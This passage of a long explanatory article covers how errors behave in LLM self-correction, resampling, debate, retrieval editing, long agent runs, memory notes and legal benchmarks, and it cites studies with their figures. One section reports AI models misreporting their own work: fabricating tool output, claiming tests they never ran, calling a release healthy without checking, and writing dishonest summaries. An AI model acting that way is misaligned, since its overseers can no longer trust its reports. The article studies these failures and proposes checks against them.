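Out of 100 claims, the outside checker flags 21 of the 30 false ones, and the model corrects 12.6 of those 21. The checker also flags 7 true claims, and the model makes 1.4 of them false. With the weak self-feedback, the model corrects 2.7 false claims and introduces 4.2 new errors.

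The same weak feedback would improve a worse draft. If half the claims were false, one round would lower the share of false claims to 48.5%. A better writing model produces drafts with an error rate closer to the break-even point, or below it, so if a developer upgrades the writer but keeps the old checker, a loop that used to reduce errors can start to increase them.

Deleting the claims that the outside checker flags, instead of revising them, removes 21 false claims and 7 true ones. That leaves 72 claims, 12.5% of them false. Two rounds of revision also reach 12.5%, but the revised answer has about 87 true claims and the shortened one has 63. Deletion even makes the weak self-feedback look useful, because it lowers the false share from 30% to 27%. Deletion lowers the false share whenever the checker flags a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones.

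### Errors that survive every round

In the equation, the checker has a new 70% chance of catching each false claim in every round. But a checker that reads the same misleading page each time, or makes the same mistake as the writer, will miss the same claims each time. Then 30% of the false claims, or 9 of the original 100 claims, will remain after any number of rounds. The good checker's loop would then settle at no less than 9% false claims, twice the 4.5% that the equation predicts.

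Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use the same equation for the accuracy of whole answers. They measure the chance that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − fb, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which is sr. If e* is the break-even point and e₀ the starting share, the share of errors after t rounds is:

**eₜ = e* + (1 − sr − fb)ᵗ × (e₀ − e*)**

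A developer can predict a model's accuracy in later rounds of revision by counting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, in the first round. Yang and colleagues did this for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and their predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds.

The paper calls the final accuracy an upper bound, but this is true only if the model starts below it. In the weak self-feedback case, accuracy starts at 70% and falls towards 60%. The test also covered only older models and the simplest kind of self-correction, in which the program asks the question again. The derivation starts with separate rates for each question, but averaging them hides the questions that a model never gets right.

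Instead of revising a rejected answer, some systems discard it and request new ones until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this approach on programming tasks. It used each task's standard tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct.

They also built a model of the process, with rates estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of the tasks are easy, and each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the programs that pass are correct on an easy task, compared with 37% on a hard task. Unlimited attempts therefore raise the share of tasks with a correct program from 56% to only 72%, and the other 28%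 end with a wrong program that passed.

Extra attempts can do harm long before that. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the third attempt in this model lowers the expected score, and if the penalty is twice the reward, the second attempt does. In experiments with a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Wrong programs become more common with each attempt because the easy tasks pass early and the hard ones remain.

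The experiments covered only coding, and the models are old, but the problem applies to any checker that sometimes accepts errors. In a loop that checks facts, the false claims that remain after several rounds will mostly be ones the checker can't recognise. If the checker finds no errors in the fifth round, that is therefore weaker evidence that the text is accurate than it seems.

### Can a model correct its own answers?

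Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, made self-feedback popular. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft, revises it and repeats the process. In Reflexion, an agent attempts a task, learns whether it succeeded, writes a note about what went wrong and tries again. Both papers reported large improvements.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that such improvements often came from the design of the tests. In Reflexion's test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the feedback depended on whether the answer matched the correct one. Another method, RCI, also used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With this signal, the program never asks the model to revise a right answer, so the model can't spoil one, and f in the equation is zero.

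Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with and without the signal. These are the accuracy scores in percent:

| Model and test | First answer | Stops when right | No stopping signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
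| GPT-4, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

If a loop stops revising as soon as an answer is correct, accuracy can rise even if the model has no skill at correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options each. Suppose a program replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random untried options and stopped when it reached the right one. It would score about 88% after two rounds, compared with 89.7% when GPT-3.5 revised its own answers.

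Without outside feedback, the wording of the prompt mattered. Asking a model to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its scores on both the arithmetic and common-sense tests fell by only half a point, or one question out of 200, after two rounds. Llama 2 still lost about 20 points on each test. None of the prompts they tried on either model raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

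Huang and colleagues objected to Self-Refine for a different reason. In one of its tasks, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require it to use all of them. The model was then told to add the missing ones in the feedback step. In Huang and colleagues' rerun, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53% to 61%. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, coverage was 82% without any feedback, and self-correction lowered it to 75%. The same objection applies to LLM-Augmenter, whose feedback message may have helped mainly by telling the model to use the evidence.

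In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction worked where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, where a reliable outside source supplied the feedback, or where developers had trained the model on large amounts of feedback data.

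They argue that the main difficulty is producing reliable feedback, since models can usually revise well once they have it. In the equation, s and f are more of a problem than r. They also propose that, for a fair test, the first answer should use every resource available to the correction step. If only the correction step can search the web, the test shows that the final answer is better than one written without search, but not that correcting a draft is better than searching before writing one.

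#### Retests on newer models

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models can reconsider an answer while they reason, before they give it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment on newer models, without outside feedback or a stopping signal. One test used SAT puzzles, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after self-correction:

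| Model | SAT puzzles | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro on SAT, 2.5 Pro on the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

All five models improved significantly on the puzzles, and Haiku corrected 74% of its wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong. On the exam, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made statistically significant gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong exam answers but changed 27% of its right ones to wrong. At these rates, revision raises the score only if more than 63% of the first answers are wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66% were, so revision could raise its score only slightly.

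The exam also favors the weaker models. Its multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so guessing would score up to 20%. Four of the five models initially scored below that, so even changing their answers at random would tend to help. Haiku changed 77% of its initially correct answers.

Stav and colleagues then compared the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Two other models rated how easily an answer to each task could be verified. Self-correction tended to produce larger gains on tasks with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. It did little or nothing on tasks such as recommending a film, which had low ratings for both verifiability and reasoning. In a word-association game, Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

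These results refute the claim that models can never correct themselves, but they fit an exception Kamoi and colleagues had already described. A model can check its solution to a SAT puzzle by substituting it into the formula, but it can't check most factual claims, such as whether Marie Curie kept a medal in a drawer, by rereading what it wrote. Part of the gain may also come from added computation, because self-correction used two or three calls while the baseline used one, and the comparison had no version that used the extra calls to vote among answers.

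*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that for small models, including reasoning models, self-correction beyond a certain length was associated with lower accuracy. Difficult questions may lead to longer attempts, so the length may not cause the errors. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test a limit on the number of correction rounds.

### Debate among several models

In a debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The hope is that each model will use the others' arguments to fix oversights in its own. A debate also produces many answers, however, and a majority vote among independent answers is a simple way to get better answers from the same model.

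Huang and colleagues repeated a well-known debate experiment on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. The original had compared debate with a vote among three answers, even though two rounds of debate generate nine. They used all 1,319 test questions instead of the original 100 and gave voting the same number of answers:

| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
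| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, so debate did help, but the improvement came from having more samples. Letting the models read one another's answers apparently made those samples less useful. If two copies make the same mistake and persuade the third, debate turns an independent correct vote into a wrong one. The comparison still favors debate in one respect, because it doesn't count the work of reading other models' answers, which voting doesn't require.

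This was an arithmetic test of a 2023 model, and different models might gain more from reading one another's responses. But debate adds no evidence about the world. If the models share an error, as Zhou and Lin's three small models sometimes did, neither a debate nor a vote will reveal it.

### Asking narrower questions

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a self-feedback method for correcting factual mistakes, called Chain-of-Verification. One model performs every step. It drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in the draft, answers them, compares those answers with the draft and writes a final version. In one variant, it answers each question in a separate prompt so that it can't copy a mistake from the draft.

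A model asked for politicians born in New York may wrongly list someone because the person is strongly associated with the city, yet answer correctly when asked "Where was this person born?" Similarly, models in Hu and colleagues' test often chose the wrong scientist although they could state the decisive facts separately. For this kind of error, a narrower question can recover knowledge that the first answer didn't use, but it can't help if the model has learned the wrong birthplace.

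Kamoi and colleagues count this as one of the few fair successes for self-feedback, because a list can be split into items that are each easy to check. They add that most real tasks can't be split so easily.

No new evidence enters the loop, so any improvement comes from the extra questions and from deleting or replacing items. Deletion can raise precision but also remove some correct names.

### Editing a finished text to match sources

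*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) looks for evidence after a model has written its answer, and is designed to work on text from any model. The large language model PaLM writes questions that cover the claims in a passage. For each question, the program searches Google, splits the first five pages into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one. PaLM then states the answers implied by the passage and by the snippet. If the two answers disagree, PaLM edits the passage as little as possible. The program rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half the text.

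Human annotators judged how many sentences had full support in the snippets before and after editing, and whether the edited passage kept the original's intent. Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an older editor, giving both the same evidence:

| Type of text | RARR: supported sentences | RARR: intent kept | EFEC: supported sentences | EFEC: intent kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90% | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16% |
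| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% → 31.5% | 93% | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6% |
| Replies in conversation | 13.2% → 28.3% | 96% | 13.2% → 48.7% | 40% |

EFEC is the better system if judged only on whether sentences are supported, but it often summarised a whole passage in one sentence or dropped the later sentences. One passage named the judge who led an Indian pay commission, and gave the year the commission was created and a wrong year for its report. EFEC kept only the year of creation. RARR corrected the report's year from 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else. Much of EFEC's gain therefore came from deleting claims, while RARR's came mostly from changing claims to match the evidence.

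RARR has the opposite weakness, because it tends to keep claims when it finds no evidence for them. After editing, more than half the sentences in every type of text still lacked full support. Some made claims too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that video games require electricity, but others were hallucinations.

Some of RARR's edits made the text worse. One passage correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page about reruns on MeTV, and RARR changed the network. In another case, a model had generated an argument that Homer Simpson needs only one hand to count to five because he has five fingers on each hand. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion alone. Checking each claim separately doesn't detect when correcting one claim undermines another.

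The wording of the search also affected the result. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the whole sentence turned up an article with the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article that listed South Carolina instead. A loop that uses its own claims as search queries may mostly find pages that repeat them.

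Gao and colleagues also tested whether the edited passages still led to correct answers. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% for the factual questions and fell by up to 2.6% for the reasoning questions. The model that wrote the drafts had no search tool, so by Kamoi and colleagues' standard the test isn't a fair comparison with searching before writing. It shows that editing a text to match evidence works better than attaching the evidence to the unedited text, but not whether a model that had read the evidence before writing would have done as well.

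### The same loop with and without a search tool

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tests outside evidence more directly. A model answered a question step by step, then criticised its answer with the help of Google searches. For each query, the program returned up to 400 characters from the top page. The model then revised its answer, for up to three rounds, and stopped early if the answer stayed the same twice in a row.

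In a second version, the model had to write the evidence itself, with the same prompt but no search. The table shows the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, in percent, on 500 questions from each of three sets:

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer, no search | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Vote among ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
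| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Search while answering (ReAct) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

On average, CRITIC added 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. Voting, which also needs no search, added 2.1. With an older model, text-davinci-003, self-feedback lowered the score on AmbigNQ and barely changed it on TriviaQA. Most of CRITIC's gain on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA therefore came from new evidence. On TriviaQA, voting did as well as CRITIC with search, so the search may have contributed no more than extra samples would.

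Self-feedback helped more with arithmetic word problems about tables. Without running any code, ChatGPT used it to raise its accuracy from 75% to 87%, close to the 89% it reached when it could run its programs. As in the newer tests, how much self-feedback helped depended heavily on the task.

The last two rows come closer to separating the effect of feedback from that of retrieval, because ReAct already searches while it answers. Adding CRITIC helped a lot on two sets of questions and slightly hurt on the third. But CRITIC ran new searches, so the gains combine the effects of better evidence and the chance to revise. On TriviaQA, ReAct also did 9 points worse than answering without search, so a large part of CRITIC's gain there may have come from recovering those points.

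#### Repairs and damage

Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC with search only on the answers that were wrong. Since that run couldn't spoil a right answer, comparing it with the ordinary run shows how many right answers the ordinary run spoiled. On AmbigNQ, accuracy was 69.6% when the program revised only wrong answers and 62.0% when it revised everything, a loss of 7.6 points. The same calculation for all three sets gives the rates in the error equation, treating the whole loop as one round:

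| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers corrected (sr) | 37% | 30% | 17% |
| Right answers spoiled (fb) | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Break-even error rate | 28% | 21% | 42% |
| Error rate before the loop | 48% | 27% | 67% |

Some of the "spoiled" answers may only have changed their wording, because the score requires an exact match. Even so, the break-even rates are high. If the loop corrected and spoiled answers at these rates, a model that started with 10% errors on TriviaQA would end with 14%. A newer model would probably spoil fewer right answers, but a loop that helped ChatGPT in 2023 may not help a model that is usually right.

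### Using the draft to search again

*Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ReFeed, a system based on the idea that even a wrong draft answer can help a search find the right page. The model first answers the question from memory. The program then searches Wikipedia for the question and the draft answer together, and the model reads the ten best documents and revises its answer.

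One question was when the film *Deadpool 2* came out. The model's draft answer was June 1, 2018. A search using only the question found a document with the same wrong date. When the draft was added to the query, the search found a passage explaining that the film had been scheduled for June 1 but came out on May 18. The wrong date helped the search because this passage mentioned it.

The extra words can also make the search return misleading passages. Asked when the third season of *Grace and Frankie* came out, the model correctly answered March 24, 2017. The search with the draft then found a passage listing the dates of several seasons, and the model changed its answer to the date of the fourth. With ordinary retrieval, which didn't return that passage, the model kept the right answer.

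To limit such damage, ReFeed compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers from before and after retrieval, and keeps the more probable answer. It also samples several draft answers and searches with each to retrieve a wider range of documents.

Unlike the RARR study, Yu and colleagues' tests include ordinary retrieval, in which the model searches before answering. With text-davinci-003 and no worked examples in the prompt, the model matched a reference answer on 29.9% of Natural Questions from memory, 31.7% with ordinary retrieval and 39.6% with ReFeed. On TriviaQA, ordinary retrieval lowered its score from 65.8% to 61.4%, while ReFeed raised it to 68.9%. These results look like strong evidence for drafting an answer before searching.

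Results for Codex, another OpenAI model of the time, show where the gain came from. This test put worked examples in the prompt and removed ReFeed's two additions one at a time:

| Version | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 43.9% | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| ReFeed | 46.4% | 76.6% | 43.5% |
| ReFeed with one draft instead of several | 45.1% | 75.9% | 42.1% |
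| ReFeed without the choice between old and new answers | 45.5% | 76.1% | 42.5% |

On Natural Questions, ReFeed scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary retrieval. Its score fell by 1.3 points when it used only one draft, and by 0.9 points when it couldn't choose between the original and revised answers. If the two losses add up, a basic loop with neither feature would have scored 44.2%, almost the same as ordinary retrieval. The same calculation gives 75.4% for TriviaQA and 41.1% for HotpotQA, both slightly below ordinary retrieval. These are only estimates, because Yu and colleagues don't report a run with neither feature. The estimates suggest that for Codex, the lead came from sampling more drafts and keeping some original answers, and little came from revising a single draft.

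The paper doesn't break down the larger gain for text-davinci-003 in the same way, so that gain may have a different explanation. Each score also depends on an exact match, and a prompt that shows the model how to format its answers can matter as much as the evidence.

### A more recent loop

Some newer evaluations still leave out a retrieval-only version. Haque and colleagues tested their system, which searches, regenerates the answer and checks its claims, on 650 questions from five benchmarks. A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with those Llama 3.1 8B gave from memory. The system's win rate was highest, at 83.7%, on questions about who held a position between two dates, and was 78.0% on questions about global statistics.

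Those are the kinds of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model is least likely to have stored, so search alone might have won most of the same comparisons. On questions that had a factual answer, between 78.8% and 86.4% of the content was grounded in the retrieved evidence. The system persistently failed on questions with false premises, giving definite answers when it should have rejected the question. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question has an answer before searching for one.

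## Errors in long agent runs and research reports

Drafting an answer and revising it twice takes a few steps, but an agent takes far more to review a folder of contracts or write a research report. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that on a test of legal work, the four leading models averaged between 56 and 64 turns per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 161. In each turn, the model writes something, usually a request to open a file or run a command, and the program returns the result.

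The results stay in the model's input, along with whatever the model wrote about them. Suppose an agent reads a contract at step 3 and notes that either party can end it with 30 days' notice, when the contract says 90. At step 20 it uses the note to build a timetable, and at step 45 it writes a memo that recommends a signing date. The reasoning in both later steps may be flawless. A checker that compares the memo with the timetable will find the memo well supported, because both rely on the false note. The same problem may partly explain why hallucination rates in HalluHard tended to rise over three answers.

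### How errors add up

If each step has a probability e of introducing an error that goes undetected, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

**1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

With a 1% chance per step, 50 steps give 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. For a run of 161 steps, the chance is 80%.

In real runs, errors cluster because some tasks are much harder than others, so the steps aren't independent. Suppose the 1% average comes from one run in ten in which every step has a 10% chance of error, while the other nine runs have none. Then only about 10% of runs contain an error, but each of those contains about five. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of clustering in their exam of easy tasks.

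An early error can also cause later ones. Suppose the first error raises the chance of error at every later step from 1% to 10%. The share of runs with at least one error stays at 39%, but the average number of errors per run rises from 0.5 to about 1.4. Neither figure is the chance that the final answer is wrong, because some errors don't affect the answer and the agent may correct others when a command fails or a later document contradicts its notes.

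Checking every step can improve or worsen these numbers. The one-round error model from the discussion of revision gives the error rate left after each check. The third and fourth rows below use that discussion's "good outside checker", with which the language model repairs 42% of errors and introduces errors into 20% of the correct steps that the checker wrongly flags.

| Check after every step | Errors left per step | Chance of at least one error in 50 steps |
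| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 39% |
| Removes 80% of errors, no false alarms | 0.2% | 10% |
| Good outside checker, wrongly flags 10% of correct steps | 2.6% | 73% |
| The same checker, wrongly flags 1% of correct steps | 0.8% | 32% |

A checker that improved a draft with 30% false claims makes this run worse. Correct steps outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so damaging even a small share of the correct steps outweighs the repairs. With the other rates unchanged, the check helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 2% of correct steps. A less risky response to a flag would also help, such as having the agent reopen the source instead of rewriting the step.

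Tests of long projects can hide how errors carry over from one task to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects that each span several simulated weeks, with up to 500 turns per task. Each task is a separate run, and in later weeks the agent may receive standard reference files in place of its own earlier work. Using these files makes the scores easier to compare, but it also removes earlier errors that would affect later tasks in a real project.

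### Decisions that conflict with the record

Researchers study these failures in traces, which are records of everything an agent wrote, did and saw. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at single decisions. They ran agents on websites, office software and coding tasks, found points where models tended to hallucinate, and saved the exact input at each one. A model under test receives this input, which includes the instructions, the history and the current screen, and chooses the next action. A judge model then classifies the action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. An action counts as hallucinated if it relies on something that the instructions, the history or the screen doesn't support.

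In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's details to Mike.

These are the shares of hallucinated actions for three of the models:

| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
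| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal can't be reached | 45.7% | 59.3% | 41.2% |
| Someone asks the agent a question it can't answer | 37.1% | 32.3% | 32.8% |
| The agent has been repeating the same actions | 32.5% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| The history contains an action that produced an error | 18.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |
| The last action didn't have the expected effect | 20.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% |
| The instructions are ambiguous or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
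| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| All situations | 29.0% | 33.9% | 30.8% |

The two rows about flawed histories are the most relevant to how errors accumulate. In about a fifth to a third of cases, the models carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, even though the input already showed that something had. Zhang and colleagues also describe a common pattern in which the model invents whatever is missing. For example, an agent might click a button that isn't on the screen or make up a reply from a colleague who hasn't responded.

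The rates are weak evidence of how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the moments most likely to cause trouble. The models are also long out of date. The judge model, o4-mini, matched human labels in only 76% of 160 sampled cases, so small differences between models may not be real.

### Finding the step that went wrong

If a program could identify the faulty step in a failed run, it could restart from there. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether models can identify that step. They define it as the earliest step where substituting a correct version and letting the run continue would make the final answer correct.

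The benchmark has 693 traces from seven agent programs, averaging 7.6 steps each. The final answer is wrong in 443 of them, but this doesn't show how often the agents normally fail, because the researchers removed runs that stopped without an answer, runs with only one or two steps, and runs on which four judge models all agreed. In one trace, the agent mislabelled three regions in its first step and passed the labels to a Python program, which led to a wrong final answer.

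People compared each answer with the correct one and traced the error back to its source. Before discussion, they agreed on the responsible step 78% of the time, so some of the cases are hard for people too. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the wrong traces, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Its success depended on the kind of error:

| Source of the error | Correct step found by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
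| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 64.4% |
| False information from the user | 50.7% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% |
| Planning | 25.4% |
| Tool use | 14.6% |

Errors in tool use include leaving out a necessary call and passing a wrong value to a tool. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on these errors, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors are harder to recognise than false sentences because a judge has to track the state of the files or apps.

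Models also had trouble telling whether a run had failed. GPT-5, the most accurate, judged 70.6% of the traces correctly, but labeling every trace a failure would have been correct for 63.9%. The selection of traces probably lowered GPT-5's score, because a trace was removed when all four judges, including GPT-5, gave the same verdict.

GPT-5 found the step responsible for the error in 40.3% of wrong traces with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Legal agents take five times that many turns. But newer models may be better at reading long traces.

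Judges did better when they saw the trace one step at a time and stopped at the first step they called wrong than when they saw the whole trace at once. GPT-5's success rate rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 19.0% to 35.9%. Averaged over three models, the judges had to read nearly three times as much text. Developers who can accept the extra reading have a good reason to check during the run, when the agent can still change course. But the step-by-step method was no better at deciding whether a trace contained an error, and a judge that stops at its first flag has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long run.

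### Checking facts before they enter memory

A long run can contain more text than a model can read at once. Many programs then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the run with a summary. Assistants that talk to the same person for months may similarly store short notes about past conversations. In both cases, the model may later read only the summary or notes, so a mistake in them becomes hard to detect.

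*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what such notes lose. On HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversations, a system that searched the original dialogue answered 74.1% of questions correctly. The score fell to 50.7% with notes that a model had extracted in a single pass. The notes took up about 13,000 tokens, compared with 157,000 for the dialogue.

Their own system, ProMem, adds several checks before it stores anything. A model drafts the notes, and another model separately lists the events in the conversation. If an event doesn't resemble any note, the program adds it to the notes. The program then matches each note to the most relevant turn of the dialogue, and an entailment classifier decides whether the turn supports it. If it doesn't, a model splits the note into atomic claims and the classifier checks each one. A language model corrects or discards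 the claims that fail, so the system doesn't have to discard a whole note because of one false detail.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes from a single pass | 50.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| ProMem without the check for missing events | 58.5% | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| ProMem without the fact check | 60.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
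| Full ProMem | 63.4% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

The fact check lowered the rate of hallucinated answers by 4 percentage points, or about a fifth. It also cut the share of incorrect notes by about a fifth, from 6.6% to 5.3%. Omissions rose by almost one percentage point, possibly because the check discarded some true details. Only about one note in 20 was wrong, so most of the remaining hallucinated answers probably have another cause, such as the model guessing when the notes don't contain the answer.

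The check was more useful when a weaker model wrote the notes. It found unsupported facts in 8.4% of notes by GPT-4o-mini and 15.8% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. But when Llama 3.1 8B did both the extraction and the answering, ProMem's notes were no more accurate than those of Mem0, a simpler system (82.3% against 82.6%). ProMem's notes were more complete, which raised the share of correct answers from 38.4% to 49.2%.

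ProMem used 11,590 tokens per session, compared with 10,020 for Mem0, but Yang and colleagues point out that the program runs the checks once and can then read the notes many times. Still, the full system answered fewer questions correctly than a search of the original dialogue did. A developer should therefore keep the original text where the agent can reopen it, and use the notes mainly to find the right passage. The check also tests only whether a note is grounded in the dialogue, so if the user gave a wrong date, ProMem will store it as a verified fact.

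### False reports about the agent's own work

An agent can also make false statements about what it has done. A tool's output reaches the model as text, so the model can generate a result that no tool returned.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models without access to a shell or database often wrote out a command and its output as if the tool had run it. On prompts that tested for this behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 74.0% of the time and Mythos Preview 15.2%. Mythos Preview tended to state that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative.

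An agent may not use the tool, so having it doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, lists several cases from work inside the company. In one, the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it concluded from a test it had never run that it had found a security issue. It also reported that a production release was healthy without checking thoroughly enough. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card, counts six recurring kinds of failure in a review of 886 internal sessions, including guesses presented as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Because 886 is the number of sessions reviewed, not the number of failures, it doesn't give a failure rate.

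Anthropic also tests how honestly its models summarise coding work. In a guide to the system card for engineering teams, Digital Applied (2026) gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures come from a targeted evaluation, so they don't measure how often everyday summaries are false. The cases from inside Anthropic also involved the model with the lower rate.

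False reports are easier to catch than most hallucinations, because the program can record every action. If the agent states that all tests passed, a simple rule can check the log for a test run that succeeded after the last change to the code, although the log can't show whether the tests checked the right thing. AA-Briefcase has a small safeguard of this sort, in which the program confirms that the files an agent names in its submission exist. AutomationBench-AA, another benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, grades only the final state of the simulated business apps, not the agent's account of what it did.

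#### Running the code

When an agent runs code, it gets a result that it didn't write, such as an error message if a command fails. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) concludes that such signals can greatly reduce errors in coding agents, but that the methods depend on the formal structure of code and don't transfer easily to fields that lack it. An agent that writes a false sentence in a memo, for example, gets no error message.

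Running code adds less when the model could have worked out the answer without it. In Gou and colleagues' test on word problems about tables, self-feedback without execution brought most of the gain, and execution added only two points. Weak tests, like those in Stroebl and colleagues' study, also limit the benefit because they accept some wrong programs. Execution doesn't check the inputs either, so if regions are mislabelled, Python will still process them and the output will look just as precise.

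### Legal work with a penalty for hallucination

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in 2026 to test agents on long assignments. According to Harvey, the instructions average 50 words, and the agent has to find the important files among less relevant ones. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about the fictional $458 million acquisition of a software company. The agent must read eight contracts and related documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo is graded on 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files, and the task counts as complete only if it meets all of them.

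The original grading had no separate check for invented statements. Artificial Analysis added one with Harvey's help after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Three judge models grade each document and compare it with the task's source files. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of judges that pass the document on every criterion.

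Vals AI runs Harvey's private tasks without the hallucination check. The last column gives its results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026):

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score with the check | Vals AI's score without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
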